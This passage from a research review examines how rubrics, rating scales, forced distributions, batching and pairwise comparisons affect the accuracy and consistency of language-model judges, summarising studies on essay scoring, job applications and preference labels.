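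Five open-weight models scored the essays with two prompts. The short prompt gave only the scale and the names of the traits if there were several. The long prompt added the full rubric, with a description of each level. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa for the short prompt, then the long one.

| Model | ASAP 2.0 (one score) | ELLIPSE (six traits) | DREsS (three traits) |
|---|---|---|---|
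| Llama 3.1 8B | .373 → .463 | .184 → .173 | .267 → .216 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .533 → .601 | .321 → .235 | .414 → .394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | .496 → .592 | .201 → .214 | .371 → .342 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .137 → .261 | .078 → .078 | .123 → .100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .117 → .299 | .070 → .100 | .091 → .074 |

With the descriptions, every model did better at giving a single overall score but worse on DREsS. Results on ELLIPSE were mixed, so the paper's advice to use short prompts for scoring several traits rests mainly on DREsS and the two smaller Llama models. Size made no consistent difference among the five models, all of which are well behind current ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the one nearly six times as large in every column.

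Averaged over traits, the models were too severe on all three collections, whichever prompt they had. The descriptions made all five models less severe on ASAP 2.0, by 0.22 to 0.79 points, and more severe on DREsS, by 0.15 to 0.21 points. On ELLIPSE, two models became more severe and three slightly less so. A detailed rubric can therefore raise or lower scores overall.

These shifts matter because kappa mixes three things: how well the judge orders the essays, how severe it is and how widely it spreads its scores. The relationship is

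kappa = (2 × correlation × judge's spread × human spread) / (judge's spread² + human spread² + bias²)

where bias is the judge's average score minus the human average. Kucia and colleagues report the spread and bias for Llama 3.1 70B, so we can work backwards to its correlation with the human scores. On ASAP 2.0, the human spread was 1.01. With the short prompt, the model's spread was 0.72 and its bias −0.39, which gives a correlation of about .62. With the descriptions, the spread was 0.91 and the bias −0.05, which gives about .61.

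| Collection | Kappa | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | .533 → .601 | .62 → .61 |
| ELLIPSE, average of six traits | .321 → .235 | .51 → .50 |
| DREsS, average of three traits | .414 → .394 | .47 → .47 |

The correlations hardly change, though they are approximate because the published figures are rounded and combine subsets of essays. For this model, the descriptions seem to have changed the severity and spread of the scores but had little effect on how the essays ranked. The correlations for individual traits changed a little more, with syntax falling from about .55 to .49 and vocabulary rising from .44 to .47.

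The descriptions reduced range restriction on ASAP 2.0 but increased it on ELLIPSE, where the average spread of the model's scores fell from 0.54 to 0.45, compared with 0.65 for human scores. They also seem to have helped the model follow the instruction to give only whole numbers. With the short prompt, it must have given many fractions on ASAP 2.0, because it matched the human score only 17.4% of the time but had an average error of 0.73 points. Whole-number scores with that match rate would have been off by at least 0.83 points on average. With the descriptions, exact matches rose to 47.1%.

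Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another and make the model default to scoring strictly. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in their writers and rubrics. Having the models score one trait at a time, with and without its description, would test the idea more directly.

### Changing only the numbers

A judge model could score inconsistently because it has no clear standard to judge by, or because it converts a sound judgement into a number badly. Explicit criteria should help with the first problem more than the second. Jo, Kim and Hee used this reasoning in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (October 2026).

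The researchers had five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. They tested 16 versions of the rating scale and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and ran from negative to positive or started at 0 or 1. The researchers rescaled every score to between 0 and 1, then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one of these features.

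Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put about a fifth of the texts in a different third of the range. A rubric that described evidence for several dimensions of each quality made almost no difference, changing the average movement by at most 0.007 for any feature.

This suggests that much of the problem comes from turning judgements into numbers, but some movement in scores is unavoidable. On a three-point scale, a judgement of 0.70 has to become 0.50 or 1.00. If judgements were spread evenly, this rounding alone would move them by 0.125 on average and put about 17% of texts in a different third. Switching between decimals and whole numbers on a three-point scale moved scores by 0.146 and put 18% to 20% of texts in a different third, so rounding could explain most of the movement. On a 21-point scale, rounding should move scores by only about 0.013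 and change the third for less than 2% of texts. The observed movement was 0.078, and again 18% to 20% of texts changed thirds. Rounding explains very little of this, though some of it is probably chance, since the three open models ran with randomness turned on.

Toxicity ratings give the clearest example of models misreading a scale. The prompt told the models to give the lowest score to a comment with no toxicity. On scales that allowed decimals and ran from negative to positive, the models scored 47% to 52% of comments in the top third, compared with 12% to 22% on scales without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues think the models treated 0 as "not toxic". A mildly toxic comment might then get a 2 whether the scale ran from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5. When the scales are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that 2 becomes 0.2 on the first and 0.7 on the second. The researchers recommend a scale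 that starts at zero for qualities like toxicity, which can be absent but have no opposite.

The study does not show whether behavioural anchors would stabilise scores. Its rubric described only low, middle and high evidence, so most points on the 21-point scale had no description of their own. Smith and Kendall's method is meant to define what particular points mean, and the study did not test that.

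The rubric also did not improve agreement with the human labels. For sentiment and toxicity, the average correlation changed by less than .01. For political leaning, agreement fell from .56 to .51, where 1 is perfect, and it fell for every model and rating scale. This drop is weak evidence that the rubric did harm, because those labels described the news outlet, not the sentence.

### More elaborate rubrics

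Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a rubric, measuring each against experts' scores. The simplest put the experts' own rubric in a single prompt. In the second, a language model rewrote the rubric, adding decision rules, examples and a role for the judge. The third split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. The fourth used a separate yes-or-no call for each item on a checklist. The last used DSPy, a program that searches for prompt wording to reduce error on artificial examples.

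The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. All have since been superseded. They scored school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers about biology and records of AI agents ordering DNA. The table shows the five judges' average error as a percentage of the score range.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
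| Experts' rubric in one prompt | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 15.6 | 25.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Separate call for each item | Not tested | Not tested | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Wording chosen by DSPy | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The experts' rubric did best on three of the four tasks. Separate calls did better on biology, mainly because they helped Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were slightly more accurate with the whole rubric.

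The more elaborate prompts sometimes failed badly. On harmful requests, four judges had errors of 43.6% or 43.7% with the rewritten rubric. On DNA orders, four judges had the same error, 18.8%, with the DSPy prompt. Such close matches between different models suggest that the prompts led them to give nearly every case the same score. The researchers suspect that the DSPy prompt was overfitted to the artificial examples.

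The title *Simpler Is Better* is easy to misread, because the paper's "simple" essay rubric has a long paragraph for each of its six scores. No judge received a scale without descriptions, so the comparison shows that adding to an expert rubric is risky, but not whether the descriptions in it help. The paper's headline result, that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, doesn't show this either. The baselines were weaker judge models using the same kind of rubric, so the figure mostly measures the difference between models.

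Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, included a condition with no rubric. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities. They tested each model with 27 prompts, which combined three levels of rubric (none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric), three levels of information about the usual spread of marks, and three ways of reaching a mark.

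The amount of rubric included in the prompt accounted for 57% of the variation in Gemini's error between prompts, but had no significant effect for GPT or Claude. For those two, the method used to reach a mark mattered most. The best prompt also differed between universities.

| University | Best combination | Typical error | Error if every essay gets the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric | 5.84 | 6.95 |
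| B | GPT, full rubric | 9.74 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini, no rubric | 6.40 | 7.02 |

At university B, the worst combination also used the full rubric, this time with Gemini. Its typical error was 13.89 marks, larger than the error from giving every essay the average mark.

The researchers chose the best and worst of 81 combinations using only about 50 essays per university, so some of these differences are luck. They held back 611 essays to test the best combinations but have not yet reported the results. Their advice to test prompts on local essays is sensible, but choosing reliably among so many prompts takes more than 50 essays.

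### Which errors anchors reduce

The evidence for level descriptions is strongest when they are used to correct the general level and spread of a single overall score. Even then, the direction of the change is hard to predict, and subtracting the judge's average error may be easier. On ELLIPSE, Kucia and colleagues needed only five human-scored essays to detect the bias in most of their tests. Level descriptions can also get a judge to use a neglected part of the scale, which subtraction can't do.

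None of these studies measured whether anchors make a judge model's scores for separate traits less alike, so the evidence on halo comes from human raters. The essay rubric that mixes argument with grammar could easily make halo worse. The studies also didn't test anchoring on earlier numbers. A longer rubric seems to do little when a model misreads the scale, and changing the numbers is a more direct fix.

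Preference labels depend on which response scores higher, so the nearly constant correlations for Llama 3.1 70B are discouraging. If other judges behave the same way, describing every score level will break some ties but seldom reverse a wrong label. Lail and Markham's one-sentence criterion, which told the judge what to check without describing the levels, improved accuracy. A developer can test both kinds of instruction on a few hundred pairs with known answers and count how often the better response scores higher.

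## Forced distributions and joint rating

Behavioural anchors describe what earns a low score, but a lenient rater can still avoid giving one. A forced distribution prevents this by fixing the share of cases that must receive each rating. For example, a company might require every manager to place 15% of employees in the top category, 70% in the middle and 15% at the bottom, however good they all are.

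### The record in firms

General Electric made forced distribution famous under Jack Welch in the 1980s, and technology companies, consultancies and financial firms copied it. Its supporters hoped to stop managers from giving everyone the same high rating. McEntire (2025) recounts in *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation* that General Electric began moving away from it around 2005, and that Microsoft dropped it in 2013 after concluding that it discouraged collaboration.

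Some firms dismiss the people in the lowest category every year. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005) simulated 30 years of this practice. They varied the share of employees dismissed, the reliability of the ratings, the quality of hiring and the number of people who left by choice. According to a Newswise press release about the study, the average potential of the workforce rose by about 16% a year for the first two years, by 2% in year six and by 1% in year ten, and stopped rising after year 20. The gains probably shrink because a new hire is less likely to be better than the person dismissed once most of the weak employees have gone. The simulation couldn't show what the dismissals would do to morale or recruitment.

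A forced distribution can also affect how hard people work. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, ran an experiment in which supervisors' ratings determined workers' bonuses. Workers were about 6% to 12% more productive when supervisors had to differentiate their ratings than when they could rate freely. The effect was less clear among people who had already worked under free ratings, and the forced distribution did harm when workers could sabotage one another. Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study comparing the two systems.

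Nothing corresponds to effort or sabotage when a judge model rates finished responses, so a quota can help only if it makes the ratings more informative.

### Small groups on a fixed curve

McEntire's simulation shows that a quota can produce wrong decisions even when the raters make no mistakes. In it, 994 software engineers work in 142 teams of seven, and each manager ranks the team perfectly, dismisses the worst engineer and promotes the best. A dismissal counts as wrong if the engineer is not in the bottom 15% of the whole company, and a promotion counts as wrong if the engineer is not in the top 15%. When engineers are assigned to teams at random, 32% of these decisions are wrong.

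Simple probability gives the same figure. Each engineer has an 85% chance of being outside the bottom 15%, so the chance that a team of seven contains nobody from the bottom 15% is 0.85⁷, or 32%. The manager of such a team still has to dismiss someone. In a second version, good engineers cluster in certain teams, as they might under good managers. The error rate then rises to 53%, because strong teams have to dismiss someone while weak teams keep several people who are worse.

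McEntire concludes that the results are "indistinguishable from random allocation", which goes too far. Dismissing engineers at random would be wrong 85% of the time.

The same problem would arise if a developer made a judge model give the lowest rating to one response in every group of five. About a third of random groups (0.8⁵) contain nothing from the bottom fifth of all responses. But a preference label depends only on the comparison within the group. If all five responses answer the same prompt, the judge may be wrong to rate the last one as bad but right to rank it below the other four. The error matters more to developers who compare scores across prompts, for example to discard weak responses.

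### Why a quota needs a group

A judge model that sees one case per prompt cannot keep to a quota, because a quota applies to a set of ratings. A manager with 20 employees can count the low ratings given so far and change some of them, but the model keeps no count from one prompt to the next. Telling it to give the lowest rating to the worst fifth of responses therefore changes what that rating means but does not ensure that a fifth of responses receive it.

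To apply this new meaning, the judge has to know how the response compares with the others. The prompt can include some of the other responses or describe how their scores are distributed. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve with an average of 42.5 and a standard deviation of 15.5. The bottom fifth is then made up of scores more than 0.84 standard deviations below the average, which means scores below 42.5 − 0.84 × 15.5, or about 29.5. A judge given the average and standard deviation can place a score of 25 in the bottom fifth without seeing any other scores.

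A developer can also impose the quota afterwards, with a program that sorts all the judge's scores and changes the lowest fifth to 1s. This guarantees the required share of each score but adds no information. If the judge gave 60% of the responses a 3, the program has to break those ties arbitrarily. Sunkavalli's rank matching of essay scores was a correction of this kind, and it worked less well than subtracting each judge's average error.

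### Percentile scales and groups of five

Rilke and Sliwka tested both ways of giving GPT-5-mini a basis for comparison. Besides the ordinary five-point scale, they used a percentile scale on which a 5 meant the best 20%, a 4 the next 20%, and so on to a 1 for the worst 20%. This is looser than a true forced distribution because the model's ratings did not have to match those shares. The model rated the chief executives and job applications one at a time, in groups of three and in groups of five.

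The model largely did not follow the required shares when rating the chief executives. It should have given a 1 to 20% of them and a 2 to another 20%. When it rated them one at a time on the percentile scale, it gave a 1 to 0.2% (one person out of about 500) and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated them in groups of five, it gave a 1 to 0.8% (about four people).

The ratings spread out more on the percentile scale and in groups, but mostly upward. The percentile scale should have a fifth of the cases at each point and so an average of 3, but the average was 3.57 when the model rated executives singly and about 3.68 when it rated them in groups of five. On the ordinary scale, the average rose from 3.41 to 3.62.

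The model did much better with the job applications. When it rated them in groups of five on the percentile scale, it gave each rating to roughly 20% of them. The next table, calculated from Rilke and Sliwka's regressions, shows the expected rating of an application written to the middle quality level (3) and the average distance between ratings and the preset level.

| Scale | Applications per prompt | Expected rating at level 3 | Average error |
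|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3.71 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 3.59 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 3.45 | 0.51 |
| Percentile | 1 | 3.68 | 0.68 |
| Percentile | 3 | 3.58 | 0.68 |
| Percentile | 5 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Rating in groups of five reduced the error by 0.24 points on the ordinary scale and 0.16 on the percentile scale. The percentile scale made almost no difference to accuracy. In groups of five, it brought the distribution of ratings close to the target, but its average error was no smaller than the ordinary scale's.

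This is possible because more of the error was downward on the percentile scale. If the preset levels average 3, as they should when chosen uniformly at random, ratings in groups of five on the ordinary scale were about 0.45 points too high on average. Their average absolute error was 0.51, so nearly all of the error was upward. On the percentile scale, ratings were only 0.19 points too high on average, but the average absolute error was 0.53, so about a third of the error must have been downward.

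Replacing an upward error that all applications share with a mixture of upward and downward errors could make preference labels worse, because only the mixture can change the applications' order. Across all group sizes, preset quality and group size together explained 78% of the variation in ratings on the ordinary scale and 72% on the percentile scale, so some of the added spread was probably noise.

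The percentile scale's labels match the preset quality levels exactly, unlike those of the ordinary scale. The model still gave bottom-level applications an average of about 2 on the percentile scale when it rated them one at a time, which settles one doubt about the earlier evidence of leniency.

In the third test, the model rated the workers who had typed text from images, and the prompt gave the average and standard deviation for all workers. On the percentile scale, its ratings showed neither leniency nor central tendency, even though it rated each worker separately. The two figures seem to have given the model a basis for comparison, as the other applications did in a group of five.

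Rilke and Sliwka report the distribution of these ratings but not how many workers the model placed in the correct fifth. Matching the target distribution can conflict with placing workers correctly, because a target of 20% in every category discourages the caution that made the teacher's IQ estimates more accurate in Cronbach's example.

### Why joint rating moved the averages in opposite directions

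Rating in groups of five raised the chief executives' average rating and lowered the applications'. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever error is stronger. When most ratings are in the middle, as they were for the executives, comparison lets the model use more of the scale, mainly the top. When most ratings are too high, it helps the model identify which items don't deserve them.

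The explanation fits both results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them, and two tasks are too few to confirm it. Calling the executives' higher ratings a correction is also odd, at least on the percentile scale, where the average moved further from 3. The prompts may matter more. Grouping five applications gives the model five texts to compare, so the weak ones look weak beside the strong ones, whereas grouping five executives adds only four more names, with no evidence about anyone's performance. The model may also avoid giving low ratings to real, named people. Having the model rate invented executives with written records would help separate these explanations.

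Rilke and Sliwka cite several studies in which people rated employees more accurately, and with more spread, when they compared them with one another. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* offers an explanation that could apply to judge models: most responses seem strong in isolation.

### How neighbouring items change a verdict

Joint rating can make an item's rating depend on which others happen to be in the prompt, a problem that average accuracy can hide. Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured this in *Judged in Company* with five open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged 2,000 items for each of three tasks: whether social media comments were harmful, whether short school answers were correct, and how many stars a review deserved. They judged every item both alone and in random batches of 25.

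In one example, a model graded a student's answer as correct on its own, partly correct in two batches and correct again in a third, with high confidence each time. Moving items to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of pass-or-fail decisions on the harm and grading tasks. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed far fewer. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Yet batching hardly affected how well the five smaller models separated the two groups of items that people had labelled, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed these changes.

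Many decisions can change even when scores move little, because some items always lie close to the cut-off. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, if half of all items pass and the batch accounts for only 1% of the variance in the underlying scores, 4.5% of decisions will differ between two random batches. This rises to 14.4% if the batch accounts for 10% of the variance.

Most of the effect came from the order of the items and the item's position in the list. Only 11% to 22% came from which items were in the batch, but this part is hard to remove. More than half of the changed decisions remained after a majority vote over nine different orders of the same batch.

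Both the neighbouring texts and the model's earlier verdicts affected its decisions. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. The first item in a batch was the most stable, as we would expect if earlier verdicts influence later ones, because no verdicts come before it.

The size of the effect depended on the task. Star ratings, which are easy to judge from the text of a review, moved across the cut-off in only 2.9% to 3.9% of cases. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the instructions to save money, so that the model doesn't reprocess them each time.

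These results don't contradict the gain in accuracy on job applications. Rilke and Sliwka used a different model and much smaller groups, and their averages don't show how much a rating depended on the other four applications. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also scored several step-by-step solutions at once to find the first mistake in each, because earlier studies had found joint judgements more reliable. It too reported a failure caused by the model learning from other items in the prompt.

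For preference labels, it is probably safest to rate responses to the same prompt together, as Cui and colleagues did with groups of four. If a developer rates two responses in different batches, a difference between their scores may come from the other responses in each batch.

### The smallest forced distribution

A choice between two responses is a forced distribution for a group of two, since the judge must rate one response better and the other worse. Both responses are in the prompt, so the judge can always meet this quota. The judge's severity can't affect the label, and ties are possible only if the developer allows them.

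*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows how much information a judge can lose by scoring responses separately. The paper's judge scored four responses to each prompt on a scale with 20 possible values, and in 99% of cases at least two responses shared the top score. On a matched set of pairs, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, while direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time.

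The judge also directly compared 3,662 pairs of responses that it had scored equally although the reference preferred one. It made a choice in 97.9% of cases and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge could therefore tell many responses apart even when it had given them the same score.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier research, which found that direct comparisons agree better with human preferences than separate scores do. But comparisons are also more easily swayed by length and tone, in both people and language models, and by which response comes first. Replacing scores with comparisons may therefore remove leniency but give superficial impressions more weight, which could make halo worse.

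### When both responses are acceptable

A forced choice also produces a label when neither response is better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. This differs from disagreement between raters, because a single person may think more than one answer is right.

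If a hundred people must choose between two condolence letters, A and B, and those who find both equally good pick one at random, the totals don't show how many people had no preference.

| Pair of letters | Really prefer A | Find both equally good | Really prefer B | Forced choices for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Second pair | 20 | 80 | 0 | 60 and 40 |

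The forced choices are identical, even though 40 people think B is the better letter in the first pair and nobody does in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the underlying opinions unless the options cover every case, for example by including a "tie" option with clear instructions for using it.

The loss of information can also mislead a developer choosing a judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models, all now superseded, on 11 tasks such as rating toxicity and fluency. For each item, they asked the models both for a single answer and for every answer that could reasonably apply. The models differed widely in how they resolved unclear cases. When GPT-3.5 Turbo called a comment "not toxic", the chance that it would also have accepted "toxic" was only 4%, compared with 44% for Mistral Small.

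On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, while Mistral Small came second from last. When the comparison covered all the acceptable answers instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out were about 30% less consistent with people's.

The reversal depends on how often people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this figure because the human raters had given only single answers. Mistral Small comes first only if the figure is about 30% or more. The researchers consider this plausible because the two models that matched people best both had figures above 30%, but they did not measure it directly in people. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer for a small sample, and about 100 items were enough in their tests.

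Their experiments used ratings, not choices between two responses, but they recommend a "tie" option for comparisons too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tests such an option by having judge models compare pairs of summaries in both orders, with and without the option to answer "Equal". In seven of eight settings, judges with the option were less likely to switch from one summary to the other when the order changed. Pairs that a judge called equal in both orders were also more alike on average than pairs with a clear winner, so the judges weren't using the option at random.

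But a judge can also be inconsistent about ties. In one setting, when GPT-5-mini could not answer "Equal", it reversed its choice in 27.1% of pairs after the summaries were swapped. When it could, it reversed its choice in only 12.8% of pairs, but in another 26.4% it chose a summary in one order and "Equal" in the other, which raised total inconsistency to 39.2%. Judges also differed in how often they answered "Equal" for the same pairs, much as lenient and severe judges differ in how often they give a 5.

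If a judge can declare ties, the developer has to decide what to do with them. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) used a judge to pick the best of several solutions. It let the judge answer "no preference", asked about each pair in both orders, and chose a winner at random when the two answers disagreed. A random winner does little harm in a tournament that has to end with one solution. But a random preference label would train the next model on a distinction the judge couldn't make reliably, so it is better to drop the pair.
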